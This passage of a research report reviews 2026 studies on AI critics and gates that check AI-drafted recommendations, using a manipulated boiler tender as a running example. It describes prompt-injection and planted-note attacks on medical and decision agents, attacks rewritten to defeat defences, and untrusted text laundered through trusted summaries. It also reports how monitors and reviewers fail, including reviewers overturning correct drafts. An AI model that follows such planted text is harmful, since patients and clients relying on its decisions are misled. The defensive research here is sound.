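| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |

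When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted most of the wrong answers it had previously flagged. By the formulas above, DeepSeek-V3.1 became stricter ($c$ fell from about 0.6 to 0), but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed ($d'$ went from about 1.5 to 1.4).

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers it judged were wrong, which favours a judge that rejects more. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 tender drafts, Claude would catch about 4 more manipulated drafts but also flag about 340 more sound ones.

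Strong judges were also swayed by the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of them if shown its reasoning. The judges also reacted to the form of the text. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one stating how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. Inserting similar sentences at the end reduced the rate only to 39.2%.

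The visible evidence in the restaurant audit probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. A reviewer that can look up the price has less need to rely on how sensible the argument sounds. But the studies also used different models and instructions, and Tu and colleagues used reasoning produced by a model rather than a template. Nobody has tested the same reviewers on the same drafts with and without the packet.

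### A program chair with the same papers as the area chair

A reviewer given all the evidence may not use it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated decisions at ICLR, a machine learning conference. An area-chair agent reads a submitted paper, four reviews and the authors' rebuttal, then writes a recommendation with reasons. A program-chair agent receives the recommendation and the same documents, then makes the final decision, which can differ from the recommendation. The area chair is the drafter in this setup, and the program chair is the reviewer.

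For 118 real submissions, the researchers replaced the original reviews with generated ones. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review, which cited the paper's contents, argued for it. The program chair followed the vague majority in 457 of 944 decisions (48%). The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Only part of this was deference to the majority. When the same models read only the paper, they disagreed with the historical decision 31% of the time, and that decision may have been wrong. The vague reviews therefore account for roughly 17 of the 48 percentage points. By this measure, the reviews had no effect on Claude Opus 5 and added 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the result. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, program chairs followed a two-to-one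 majority 28% of the time, a three-to-one majority 53% of the time and a four-to-one majority 62% of the time.

The program chair agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of the 944 cases, so the second decision added almost no safeguard. Xie and colleagues conclude that the area chair defers to the majority and the program chair then upholds the result.

That describes the outcome well but doesn't establish its cause. The area chair's reasoning may have persuaded the program chair, or the program chair may have read the same reviews and made the same mistake independently. The second explanation is plausible because each model appears to have played both roles. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to remove or reverse the area chair's recommendation, and none of their controls did so.

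In one version, both agents were told their duties. The program chair was instructed to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes. It then followed the vague majority 28% of the time instead of 48%, but it still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases, so most of the improvement probably came from better recommendations by the area chair. But in a control version, where a detailed majority supported the historical decision, the instructions lowered agreement with that majority from 99% to 91%.

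The vague reviews were part of the material the agents were meant to use, so the experiment tests how a reviewer weighs authorized evidence. A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the false claim about Arden's certificate. A judge agent read the record of a real US Supreme Court case and the arguments of both sides, one of which misstated a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided. The agent repeated the misstatement as true in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. The true rate may be even lower, since human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 such rulings they checked. However, the models may have remembered some of the cases from training.

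Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that one side had got it wrong. Only 9% explicitly corrected the error under the basic instructions, and 25% did when the instructions listed the judge's duties. Silently using the correct fact is good enough for a ruling, but a critic that does so doesn't tell the drafter what to fix or alert the officer to the error.

### Withholding the reasoning or showing it

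In both the restaurant audit and the court cases, models were good at checking a definite claim against a record. They did worse when they had to weigh arguments or respond to an account of how careful someone else had been. These results favour giving the critic claims to check without the narrative around them.

In *TumorBoard*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for planning brain tumour treatment. Specialist agents submit short claims, each with its evidence, the period it applies to, a confidence level and any conditions that must hold first. The critic receives the patient's case and these claims but not the agents' hidden reasoning. It searches for missing evidence, outdated advice, treatments unsafe for the patient, and overconfident wording. A specialist must answer a challenge with new evidence, a revised claim, lower confidence or a request for human review, so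 it can't just repeat its argument more fluently.

In a test of 360 cases, the full system made harmful recommendations 3.9% of the time, compared with 6.9% when Liu and colleagues removed the critic. This is some evidence that the critic helps. It doesn't show whether withholding the drafter's reasoning from the critic helps, because they did not test a critic that could see it.

Withholding the wrong material from a reviewer can defeat the purpose of the review. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) sees the draft and its specification but not the sources, so it must judge whether the writing is clear and convincing on its own. That may suit an academic article, but in the tender, the draft for Brook is clear and convincing, and a critic without the register extract could not tell that it is wrong.

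Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, avoid the problem of persuasive reasoning by making the decision again. They work with models that return only a probability, an option or a score. Their Provenance Gate compares the decision a model makes with outside comments to the one it makes from the record and authorized additions alone. If the comments changed the decision, the gate returns the second one and holds the change back. Because the second run excludes the comments, their wording can't influence it. The gate blocked every attack the researchers replayed, using at most one extra query.

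For the tender, this would mean running the drafter again without the stranger's email and comparing the two recommendations. If one recommended Brook and the other Arden, that would be a strong warning. But the gate does not review a draft or explain what is wrong with it, and it depends on a correct record of which sources have authority.

The case for showing reviewers the drafter's reasoning is that it can contain a warning that the draft leaves out. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of recommendation requests with faulty premises, compared the private reasoning of seven models with their final answers. When the reasoning identified a faulty premise, the final answer failed to mention it 27% of the time. A drafter might similarly note in its reasoning that a certificate is valid according to the register but lapsed according to an email, then mention only the lapse in its draft.

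Private reasoning could be even more useful for the draft that compares only Brook and Calder. The draft doesn't indicate why Arden is missing, but the reasoning might show that the assistant followed an instruction in the file to treat Arden as withdrawn. The critic can detect the omission without the reasoning, but with it the office would learn where the instruction was and could check whether it had affected other tenders.

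This works only if the drafter noticed something wrong, and one agent in the AgentDojo experiments described earlier hardly ever expressed doubt about the instructions planted for it.

*PlanGuard* (2026), which reviews tool actions, uses the agent's reasoning only in unclear cases. A planner that sees only the user's instruction and the available tools lists the expected actions. Software approves exact matches and blocks unexpected tools. When the tool is expected but the details differ, a model compares the action with the user's instruction and the agent's stated thought. The thought can help explain a harmless difference, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week", but a misled agent could explain a planted detail just as readily.

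The drafter's reasoning is useful largely because it may name the source of a claim. If the office requires a source beside every claim, the draft can provide this without the persuasive text, in entries such as "Arden's certificate has lapsed; email from unknown sender." The critic can then tell that the source is outside the packet without reading about the two other councils or the urgent deadline. A manipulated drafter might leave the source blank or give a false one. The critic should send back a draft with a missing source, and ordinary software can check whether a cited document is in the packet.

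It is probably best for the critic to reach its verdict from the packet, the recommendation and the claims with their sources. A separate call can then read the drafter's full reasoning to help write the note to the drafter, but it should not be able to change the verdict. If the reasoning behind a passing recommendation mentions a suspicious email, someone should check the mailbox, but the office has no reason to send back a correct award. Some products already remove the agent's own text before review, though they review actions rather than recommendations.

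This order of work is untested with recommendations. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues would suit a test, because its manipulation cases already separate clean evidence from manipulated evidence. Researchers could let a drafter read everything, give the critic only the clean evidence, and compare the critic's catch rates and false alarm rates with the drafter's reasoning shown and withheld.

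## Planted text inside the packet: the medical-record case

Unlike researchers running a test with labelled evidence, an office usually doesn't know which items are clean. Suppose someone slips an "independent assessment" into the boiler tender folder, and it concludes that Arden is not ready for a winter contract. The drafter recommends Brook and cites the assessment. The critic looks for the source, finds it in the packet and marks the claim as supported.

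The written rule would still protect this tender, because eligibility depends only on the register. Many decisions have no such rule. A doctor, for example, weighs test results against earlier opinions and published guidance, all of which may be in the patient's record. Planted text can get into the record too. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that it can arrive through a compromised plug-in or retrieval system without the user noticing.

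In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 model configurations on medical questions. Average accuracy was 71.1%, but it fell to 38.0% when the researchers added a single false statement supporting a wrong answer. The models abandoned 51.5% of their previously correct answers, and 69.5% when the statement was presented as coming from a guideline, a discharge note or a standard procedure. A panel of clinicians reviewed some of the misled answers and found potential for serious harm in 38.2% of them. These results show how easily a drafter can be misled, but they don't show how often a critic would notice, because no critic checked the answers before scoring.

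### Testing judgments against findings

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) built a defence for records of this kind. In their main example, a team of AI agents reads the record of a newborn exposed to HIV and correctly recommends zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. The researchers then add a note claiming that expert consensus favours reassurance, and the agents recommend reassurance instead.

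The defence starts after the agents have decided. It uses a distinction doctors already make in their notes, between what someone reported or measured and what a clinician concluded from it. Sakib and colleagues call these observations and interpretations. Diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims are interpretations.

A small model, the labeler, labels each sentence in the record as an observation or an interpretation. Sentences that are mixed or unclear count as interpretations. A larger model, the screener, then reads the interpretations alongside the decision. If none of them supports the decision or rules out an alternative, the decision stands, because text that does not favour an outcome probably did not cause it. In the newborn's case, the planted note supports reassurance, so the defence continues.

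A third call, the checker, receives the observations, the question, any answer options and the interpretations, but not the agents' decision. It passes an interpretation only if the observations and its own medical knowledge support it. It is instructed to ignore any person, study or institution named as the source. It passes a statement that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk, and fails the note about expert consensus. The defence deletes the failed note and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The agents decide again and return to zidovudine.

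This defence compares the packet's opinions with its facts, so an office could run it first and then have the action critic compare the draft with what remains of the packet.

The separate check works because a model can often recognize a bad claim that has just misled it. Sakib and colleagues took records in which a model had followed the planted text and asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of those records. The check also works better when the text is kept separate from the findings. When the researchers removed the labeler, the checker read the whole record and could treat the planted text as evidence for itself. The expert-consensus attack then succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% under the full defence.

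### Attack success before and after

The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a dataset drawn from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, Sakib and colleagues chose a wrong answer at random and wrote eight different passages supporting it. Two gave the model instructions, and six were meant to persuade it. They added one passage at a time to the end of the record. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from the correct one to the chosen wrong one.

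They tested a single model and two systems of cooperating agents. MDAgents assigns a case to one agent or a team according to its difficulty, and MedAgents has specialist agents discuss the case until they agree. The systems ran on Qwen3.8-27B or Llama-3.3-70B, both models with downloadable weights. The strongest of the seven existing defences was PromptArmor, which asks a model to find and remove planted text.

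| System | Attack success, no defence | With PromptArmor | With the new defence | Accuracy without an attack, no defence → new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9% → 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3% → 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4% → 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2% → 82.9% |
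| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4% → 81.2% |

Using more agents did not reliably help. MDAgents did worse than the single model on Llama, because every agent read the same planted passage. The share of records in which most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer rose from about one in five without an attack to almost two thirds with one.

The defence also worked on questions from Zhou and colleagues. It cut the attack success rate for MDAgents on Qwen from 25.5–36.1%, depending on the subset, to 3.8–5.4%. PromptArmor flagged none of the misleading text in that test because it screens for instructions, and the text contained only arguments.

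The remaining test is the closest to a drafted recommendation. The benchmark *MPIB* (2026) plants unsafe advice in retrieved medical documents, and the systems answer in free text. On Qwen, a judge model rated MDAgents' answers as harmful in 26.5% of 582 cases without the defence and 14.1% with it. On Llama, the share fell from 33.3% to 19.9%. These improvements are much smaller than those on multiple-choice questions. But the measure counts every harmful answer, so some of the remaining ones may be unrelated to the planted text.

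Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could retry. Sakib and colleagues let another model rewrite the planted passage up to five times, showing it the system's answer after each attempt. On 100 MedQA cases, these attacks succeeded 27% to 35% of the time with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. Someone who plants a note in a hospital record may never see the recommendation, but a firm that bids for many contracts learns who wins and could use that to revise its planted text.

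### True judgments that the checker deletes

Without an attack, the defence reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. It intervened in about 1% of clean records and changed 0.2% of the correct answers. This is encouraging, but exam questions give the defence little to delete because they usually present the findings and leave the judgment to the candidate, whereas real patient records contain many judgments by other people.

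Sakib and colleagues measured that loss by adding a true note in the same style as the planted text, but supporting the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen, including on the hardest subset of questions.

| Questions | No note | True note, no defence | True note, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest subset from Zhou and colleagues | 37% | 83% | 52% |

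The defence lost roughly two thirds of the benefit on the hardest questions. The checker keeps a note only if it can confirm it, and it often fails to do so on questions the model can't answer. A specialist's opinion would be most useful on those questions. Of the cases where the checker deleted a true note and the system then answered wrongly, 92% involved questions the system also got wrong when it was given no note.

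Skipping the checker and deleting every interpretation in a suspicious record worked less well than the full defence. In a smaller test with 50 of the hardest questions, a single model given a true note answered 52% correctly under the full defence and 40% without the checker. Using one call to read the whole record and list its unsupported sentences reduced this to 34%, because the call also flagged parts of the case description.

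Deleting true judgments can also make the next attack easier. In a second version of their test, Zhou and colleagues showed the model a true statement supporting the correct answer and false statements supporting all the wrong ones. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 51.5% when the model saw a single false statement and no opposing statement.

#### What a clinician's opinion is worth

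In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked 21 configurations of eight models to list possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, with an expert clinician's notes, or with misleading notes. They ran every case 20 times in each condition. The expert notes included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading notes left it out and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not copy the clinician.

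With expert notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. With misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o. On these averages, hiding all clinicians' opinions from the model would lead to more correct diagnoses only if at least 79% of the notes were misleading.

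That figure overstates the downside of hiding opinions. Some of the improvement with expert notes must have come from copying, since the answer was on the clinician's list, and a clinician who already has the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it repeated. The calculation also ignores the harm from bad advice. Of the misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high, repeated 11.1%.

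Making a model harder to persuade doesn't solve the problem either, because it can also make the model reject corrections. Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models after they had chosen a diagnosis. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 accepted the right diagnosis in 86.4% of the runs in which it had been wrong, and resisted a plausible wrong one in 54.3% of the runs in which it had been right. With more reasoning, it resisted the wrong diagnosis in 93.8% of runs but accepted the right one in only 26.3%.

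Keeping the advice but marking it as uncertain worked better. The researchers tested three changes: a sentence in which the clinician admitted a lack of confidence, a system prompt that described the clinician as inexperienced, and both together. Misleading notes had reduced the rate at which GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three changes closed that gap while preserving the benefit of expert notes. They were less reliable against the most dangerous advice, and one made GPT-5 repeat more of the potentially fatal steps.

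The checker in the medical-record defence can only keep an interpretation or delete it. When an action critic cannot confirm a judgment that could change the decision, it could instead mark the sentence containing that judgment and send the case to a person. Sakib and colleagues did not test this, and it would take a lot of reviewers' time if most hard cases contained such a sentence.

### When a finding is false

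Sakib and colleagues exclude false findings from the scope of their defence. The defence takes the observations as given, so someone has to check a suspicious laboratory value at its source.

A false finding could get past the checker and also lead it to delete a true statement. Suppose someone alters the newborn's record so that the viral load appears undetectable. The true statement about high risk no longer fits the findings, which might lead the checker to delete it, and the planted reassurance becomes easier to justify.

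The labeler's instructions also classify a patient's medical history, including earlier diagnoses, as observation. This is sensible, since doctors don't prove a patient's diabetes again at every visit. But it also means that an earlier misdiagnosis counts as evidence in later decisions.

Such errors can occur without an attacker. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied what happens when one AI model reads notes written by another. They sampled 300 hospital admissions and had a model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into an existing note. A second model then summarized the hospital stay. The main summarizing model repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was a common companion of the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem.

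The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier, and at most 0.6% presented the diagnosis as confirmed. The researchers did not repeat the process over several rounds of notes, so we don't know how often a possible diagnosis eventually gets recorded as part of the patient's history. A clinician reviewed a sample of 24 inserted diagnoses and judged only 14 to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

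The stranger's email in the boiler tender raises the same difficulty. "Arden's certificate has lapsed" reads like a finding, so if a clerk had saved the email in the folder, a labeler would probably classify the sentence as an observation and let the checker use it as evidence. Only a record of who supplied the sentence would show that it should not count.

### Letting only authorized entries change a decision

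The Provenance Gate of Wang and colleagues reruns a decision without the outside comments. It relies on such a record, in which the application labels every entry added to a case with its author's role. For example, the registrar could be authorized to supply facts about certificates, while an unknown sender is not.

The gate uses three decisions by the same model $M$:

$$d_b = M(s_0), \qquad d_n = M(s_0 \oplus A \oplus U), \qquad d_T = M(s_0 \oplus A)$$

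Here $s_0$ is the original record, $A$ is the set of authorized entries, $U$ is the set of unauthorized ones, and $\oplus$ means adding entries to the record. The decision before any new entries is $d_b$, the decision after all of them is $d_n$, and the trusted decision, after only the authorized ones, is $d_T$. The application has normally made the first two decisions already, so only $d_T$ needs an extra query. If no authorized entry has arrived, $d_T$ equals $d_b$ and no extra query is needed.

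The gate allows an authorized entry to change the facts, but not to change the rule unnoticed. The query that produces $d_T$ also includes a second question, the rule probe, about whether any added entry changes or reinterprets the rule for the decision. If authorized entries have changed the decision, the gate accepts the new decision only when the model assigns at least a 50% probability that the entries did not change or reinterpret the rule. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person, as it does when the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

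The next table applies the gate to the boiler tender, where the original record supports Arden.

| New entries | Decision with all entries | Trusted decision | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email about Arden | Brook | Arden | Returns Arden and reports the attempted change |
| Registrar's correction that Arden's certificate had lapsed | Brook | Brook | Accepts Brook |
| Registrar's correction and an outsider's defence of Arden | Arden | Brook | Accepts Brook |
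| Manager's note that references should outweigh price | Calder | Calder | Sends the case to a person |

In the third row, the outsider's comment cancels the registrar's correction, so the award is still to Arden after the entries arrive. A gate triggered only by a changed decision would miss this.

#### Results and their limits

Wang and colleagues tested the gate against outside comments that added no facts but argued for a different reading of the case. These comments changed 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%) by Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. When the researchers replayed those 75 attacks with the gate in place, it blocked 74 of the changes and sent the remaining case to a person. It also blocked all 225 successful attacks on five other models.

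Four defences changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore the comments or by marking them as untrusted. They stopped 41% to 57% of the replayed attacks on Jev. After the researchers rewrote the comments to defeat each defence, the defences reduced the number of successful attacks by only 24% to 38%. Rewriting the comments doesn't help against the gate, because its second run leaves them out.

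In a separate test with 18 records and a fixed rule for the correct answer, the gate on Jev allowed every legitimate change by an authorized source. On the smallest model, it wrongly held back 45.5% of them because the rule probe misclassified new facts as new rules. Another model, kev-9B, followed none of the manipulations and had none of its legitimate changes held back, but its final accuracy was only 75%. The gate controls which entries can influence the model but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

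Like the critic, it holds back messages from outsiders even when they are right, and the researchers recommend passing such messages to an authorized reviewer. An office could easily do this with one email, but it would be harder with hundreds of comments.

Wang and colleagues state that the gate can't catch a compromised authorized source or unlabelled text that someone inserts into the original record. The gate treats both as trusted. The rule probe might detect an attempt to change the rule, but it doesn't check whether an authorized fact is true. Text planted in a trusted patient record therefore defeats the gate as they tested it, though the medical-record defence might catch it if it contains a judgment rather than a finding. Using both defences would cover more cases, but a false finding from an authorized source would pass through both.

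A label can also be wrong even if nobody has broken into a trusted account. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes an objection to defences that infer trust from a text's content or history. An attacker can get untrusted text restated in the agent's own summary, repeated by a trusted tool, or apparently confirmed by several other entries. In the tender, an assistant might summarize the office mailbox and save the summary as an office document, and the stranger's claim about Arden would then be labelled as coming from the office.

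*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents' stored memory. Anything derived from untrusted text remains untrusted, even after a trusted tool repeats it, until at least two independent trusted sources support it. Under this rule, the summary of the mailbox would keep the stranger's label. The two-source requirement is harder to apply to the tender, because a certificate's validity depends only on the register. A copy of the register on the council's website would not be an independent second source, because it would repeat any false entry.

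## Reviewers with the power to overrule

Suppose the drafter correctly recommends Arden for the boiler contract and the critic wrongly objects. If the critic can only add a comment, the officer can check the register extract and sign anyway. But if the critic can replace the recommendation, its mistake may lead directly to Brook getting the contract.

A corruption is a change from a correct draft to a wrong one, and a repair is the opposite. A critic that repairs most of the wrong drafts it sees can still leave the office worse off if it corrupts a larger number of correct ones.

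### Repairs minus corruptions

In an invented example, an office handles 100 drafts, of which 90 are right. The critic corrects 60% of the 10 wrong drafts, a gain of 6. It also wrongly changes 8% of the 90 right ones, a loss of about 7. The office ends up with about 89 right decisions, one fewer than without the critic.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general formula:

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,c - p_0\,\gamma$$

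Here $p_0$ is the share of drafts that are right before the review, $c$ is the share of wrong drafts that the review repairs, and $\gamma$ is the share of right drafts that it corrupts. This is plain bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of drafts whose correctness someone has checked before and after. The review helps only if

$$c > \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\gamma$$

The next table applies the same invented critic, with a 60% repair rate and an 8% corruption rate, to three drafters.

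| Right before review, per 100 drafts | Repaired | Corrupted | Net change | Highest corruption rate at which the critic breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 6 | +9 | 20% |
| 90 | 6 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.7% |
| 98 | 1.2 | 7.8 | −6.6 | 1.2% |

A critic that improves a poor drafter's recommendations can therefore make a good drafter's worse, so an office that upgrades its drafter should test the critic again. The formula counts all errors equally, but an office might accept seven slightly more expensive contracts to prevent six fraudulent ones. In that case, it should weight repairs and corruptions by how serious the errors are. A false alarm becomes a corruption only if someone acts on it.

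Published accuracy figures often don't show how often a reviewer corrects wrong answers and how often it overturns right ones. Reitich reanalysed a test in which GPT-4 reconsidered its own answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must have overturned at least 8 right answers, and could have overturned as many as 17 if it also corrected all nine wrong ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports both counts for Llama-3.1-70B on *BoolQ*, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model corrected 122 of its errors and overturned 159 right answers.

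The rates also depend on which model advises which. In Reitich's own experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading Mistral's solutions. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral repaired 263 wrong answers, corrupted 10 right ones and went from 35% to 85%. Neither model was reviewing a recommendation, but the result suggests that a critic's rates may not carry over to a different drafter.

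### Replacing a decision only on evidence

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested how much authority a reviewer should have. In each task, an agent proposes one of seven options. It must pick the best option that meets a binding requirement, such as a budget limit. Ali gave reviewers proposals that were correct, that violated the requirement, or that met it but were not the best available (suboptimal).

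Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision if software can read it. Under evidence-gated authority, the recommendation takes effect only if the reviewer's written record shows that the proposal violates the requirement and that the replacement satisfies it. Software checks the record against the task data. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the reviewer's skill can't explain any difference between the rules' results.

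The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two fairly small models with downloadable weights. They reviewed 96 public policy choices and 96 project portfolio choices. The table compares how often the final choice was the best one. Each figure is the rate under the evidence gate minus the rate under broad authority, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where Ali gives them.

| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals | Suboptimal proposals |
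|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 (50.0 to 68.8) | −51.0 (−60.4 to −40.6) |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 (31.3 to 51.0) | −87.5 (−93.8 to −80.2) |

The signs of the effects are expected, because the gate never changes a compliant proposal and so can't spoil a correct one or improve a suboptimal one. The experiment shows how large the effects are. With broad authority on the policy tasks, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals. The gate prevented all of these errors. On proposals that violated the requirement, the only loss from the gate was 2.1 points for Qwen on portfolios (−5.2 to 0.0).

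These reviewers were bad at the policy tasks. When Ali asked them to make the proposals themselves, Qwen found the best policy in 8 of 96 cases and Mistral in 4, so it makes sense that they spoiled correct proposals when reviewing. In an earlier, easier version in which only one option met the requirement, broad authority led Qwen to corrupt 8 of 96 correct proposals and Mistral 5. A stronger reviewer of the boiler tender would probably do less damage than either.

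Suboptimal proposals matter a great deal for the tender because the draft for Brook is one of them. Brook has a valid certificate, so the draft breaks no eligibility requirement, but Brook's bid isn't the cheapest eligible one. A gate that let the critic act only on ineligible bidders would leave this manipulated decision in place. The office would also have to accept proof that a cheaper bidder has a valid certificate, which software could confirm from two prices and one line of the register. Such a proof would be much harder to write for a decision about which firm gives better service.

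#### Giving the reviewer a choice

On the original form, Ali asked the reviewer for a recommendation every time. The reviewer could recommend the existing proposal, but the form may have encouraged changes. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate.

Qwen became very cautious. It kept all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of the 48 that violated the requirement. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one. It also repaired 47 of the 48 violations and found the best option for 30 of the 48 suboptimal proposals, but introduced five new violations.

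Compared with the original form on the same tasks, the new form's explicit choice raised the share of correct proposals that survived broad review by 81.3 points for Qwen (70.8 to 91.7) and lowered it by 10.4 points for Mistral (−20.8 to −2.1). An office that tested the new form only with Qwen would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Adding the evidence gate to the new form made no difference for Qwen. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements.

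Neither model escalated any case, so an instruction to escalate when unsure may not be enough. Making the reviewer write out more of its evidence did not reliably help. When Ali required one more figure in the record, Mistral found the best policy more often, but its choices also violated the requirement more often. Qwen found the best policy less often.

How much authority a reviewer should have depends on how often the drafts are already correct. With Qwen as reviewer, the gate beat broad authority when more than 46% of the portfolio proposals that met the requirements were already correct. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%. An office whose drafts are usually right is well above both thresholds. But they come from synthetic tasks with seven options in a table, and Ali does not present them as estimates for real deployments.

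### Accurate warnings that make things worse

A critic that predicts failure well can still do harm when it acts. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to watch an agent at work and predict whether it would fail. On held-out tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would rate a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. This critic reviewed steps in a task rather than finished recommendations.

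When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. They used three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents; GAIA, which has varied assistant tasks; and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. The table compares each agent's success rate without the critic to its rate with the best of the four versions.

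| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The effects ranged from a 30-point loss to a 2.8-point gain, even with the best version in each case. That gain was statistically significant, but Vasudev and colleagues treat its size as uncertain.

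Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a single action could make it drop a correct answer and start searching. Changing the timing or wording of interventions altered the harm but didn't eliminate it. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% when the system intervened just as often but at random. Replacing the standard warning with a longer explanation helped Qwen but reduced MiniMax's success rate from 37% to 25%.

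Better predictions of failure would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

A critic that reads a finished recommendation does not interrupt a task midway, so the early-step problem may be smaller for a tender. But a high catch rate still does not mean that the office's final decisions will improve.

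*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) offers some evidence that a more selective system can help. Its router was trained on pairs of runs that continued from the same point, one with an intervention and one without. The router raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% and never intervened in the evaluated runs that had no planted error.

#### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues propose testing a critic on about 50 tasks before deployment, with and without intervention. The pilot estimates the failure rate $p$, the recovery rate $r$ (the same as Reitich's $c$) and the disruption rate $d$ (the same as $\gamma$). The critic is worth deploying only if

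$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

by some margin. In the ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, the agent failed about 89% of the time, the critic rescued 12% of failures, and it disrupted 56% of successes. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain.

A 50-draft pilot is better at detecting a critic that does serious harm than at showing that a critic is safe. In the tender office, where 2% of drafts are manipulated, the pilot would include about 49 sound drafts and one manipulated one. If the critic corrupted none of the 49, its true corruption rate could still be as high as 6%, using the usual 95% limit. A critic that repairs 60% of manipulated drafts must corrupt fewer than 1.2% of sound ones to repair more drafts than it corrupts. Showing this would take about 250 sound drafts with no corruptions, plus a separate set of manipulated drafts to measure repairs.

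#### What a warning has learned

A prediction can also be accurate for a reason that doesn't help the drafter. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied programs that predict whether a coding agent will fail. They built a score based only on how often other models failed the same task. Its AUROC was 0.92, against about 0.62 for predictors that read the agent's work. After they controlled for task difficulty and the model's general ability, reading the work did not measurably improve the predictions.

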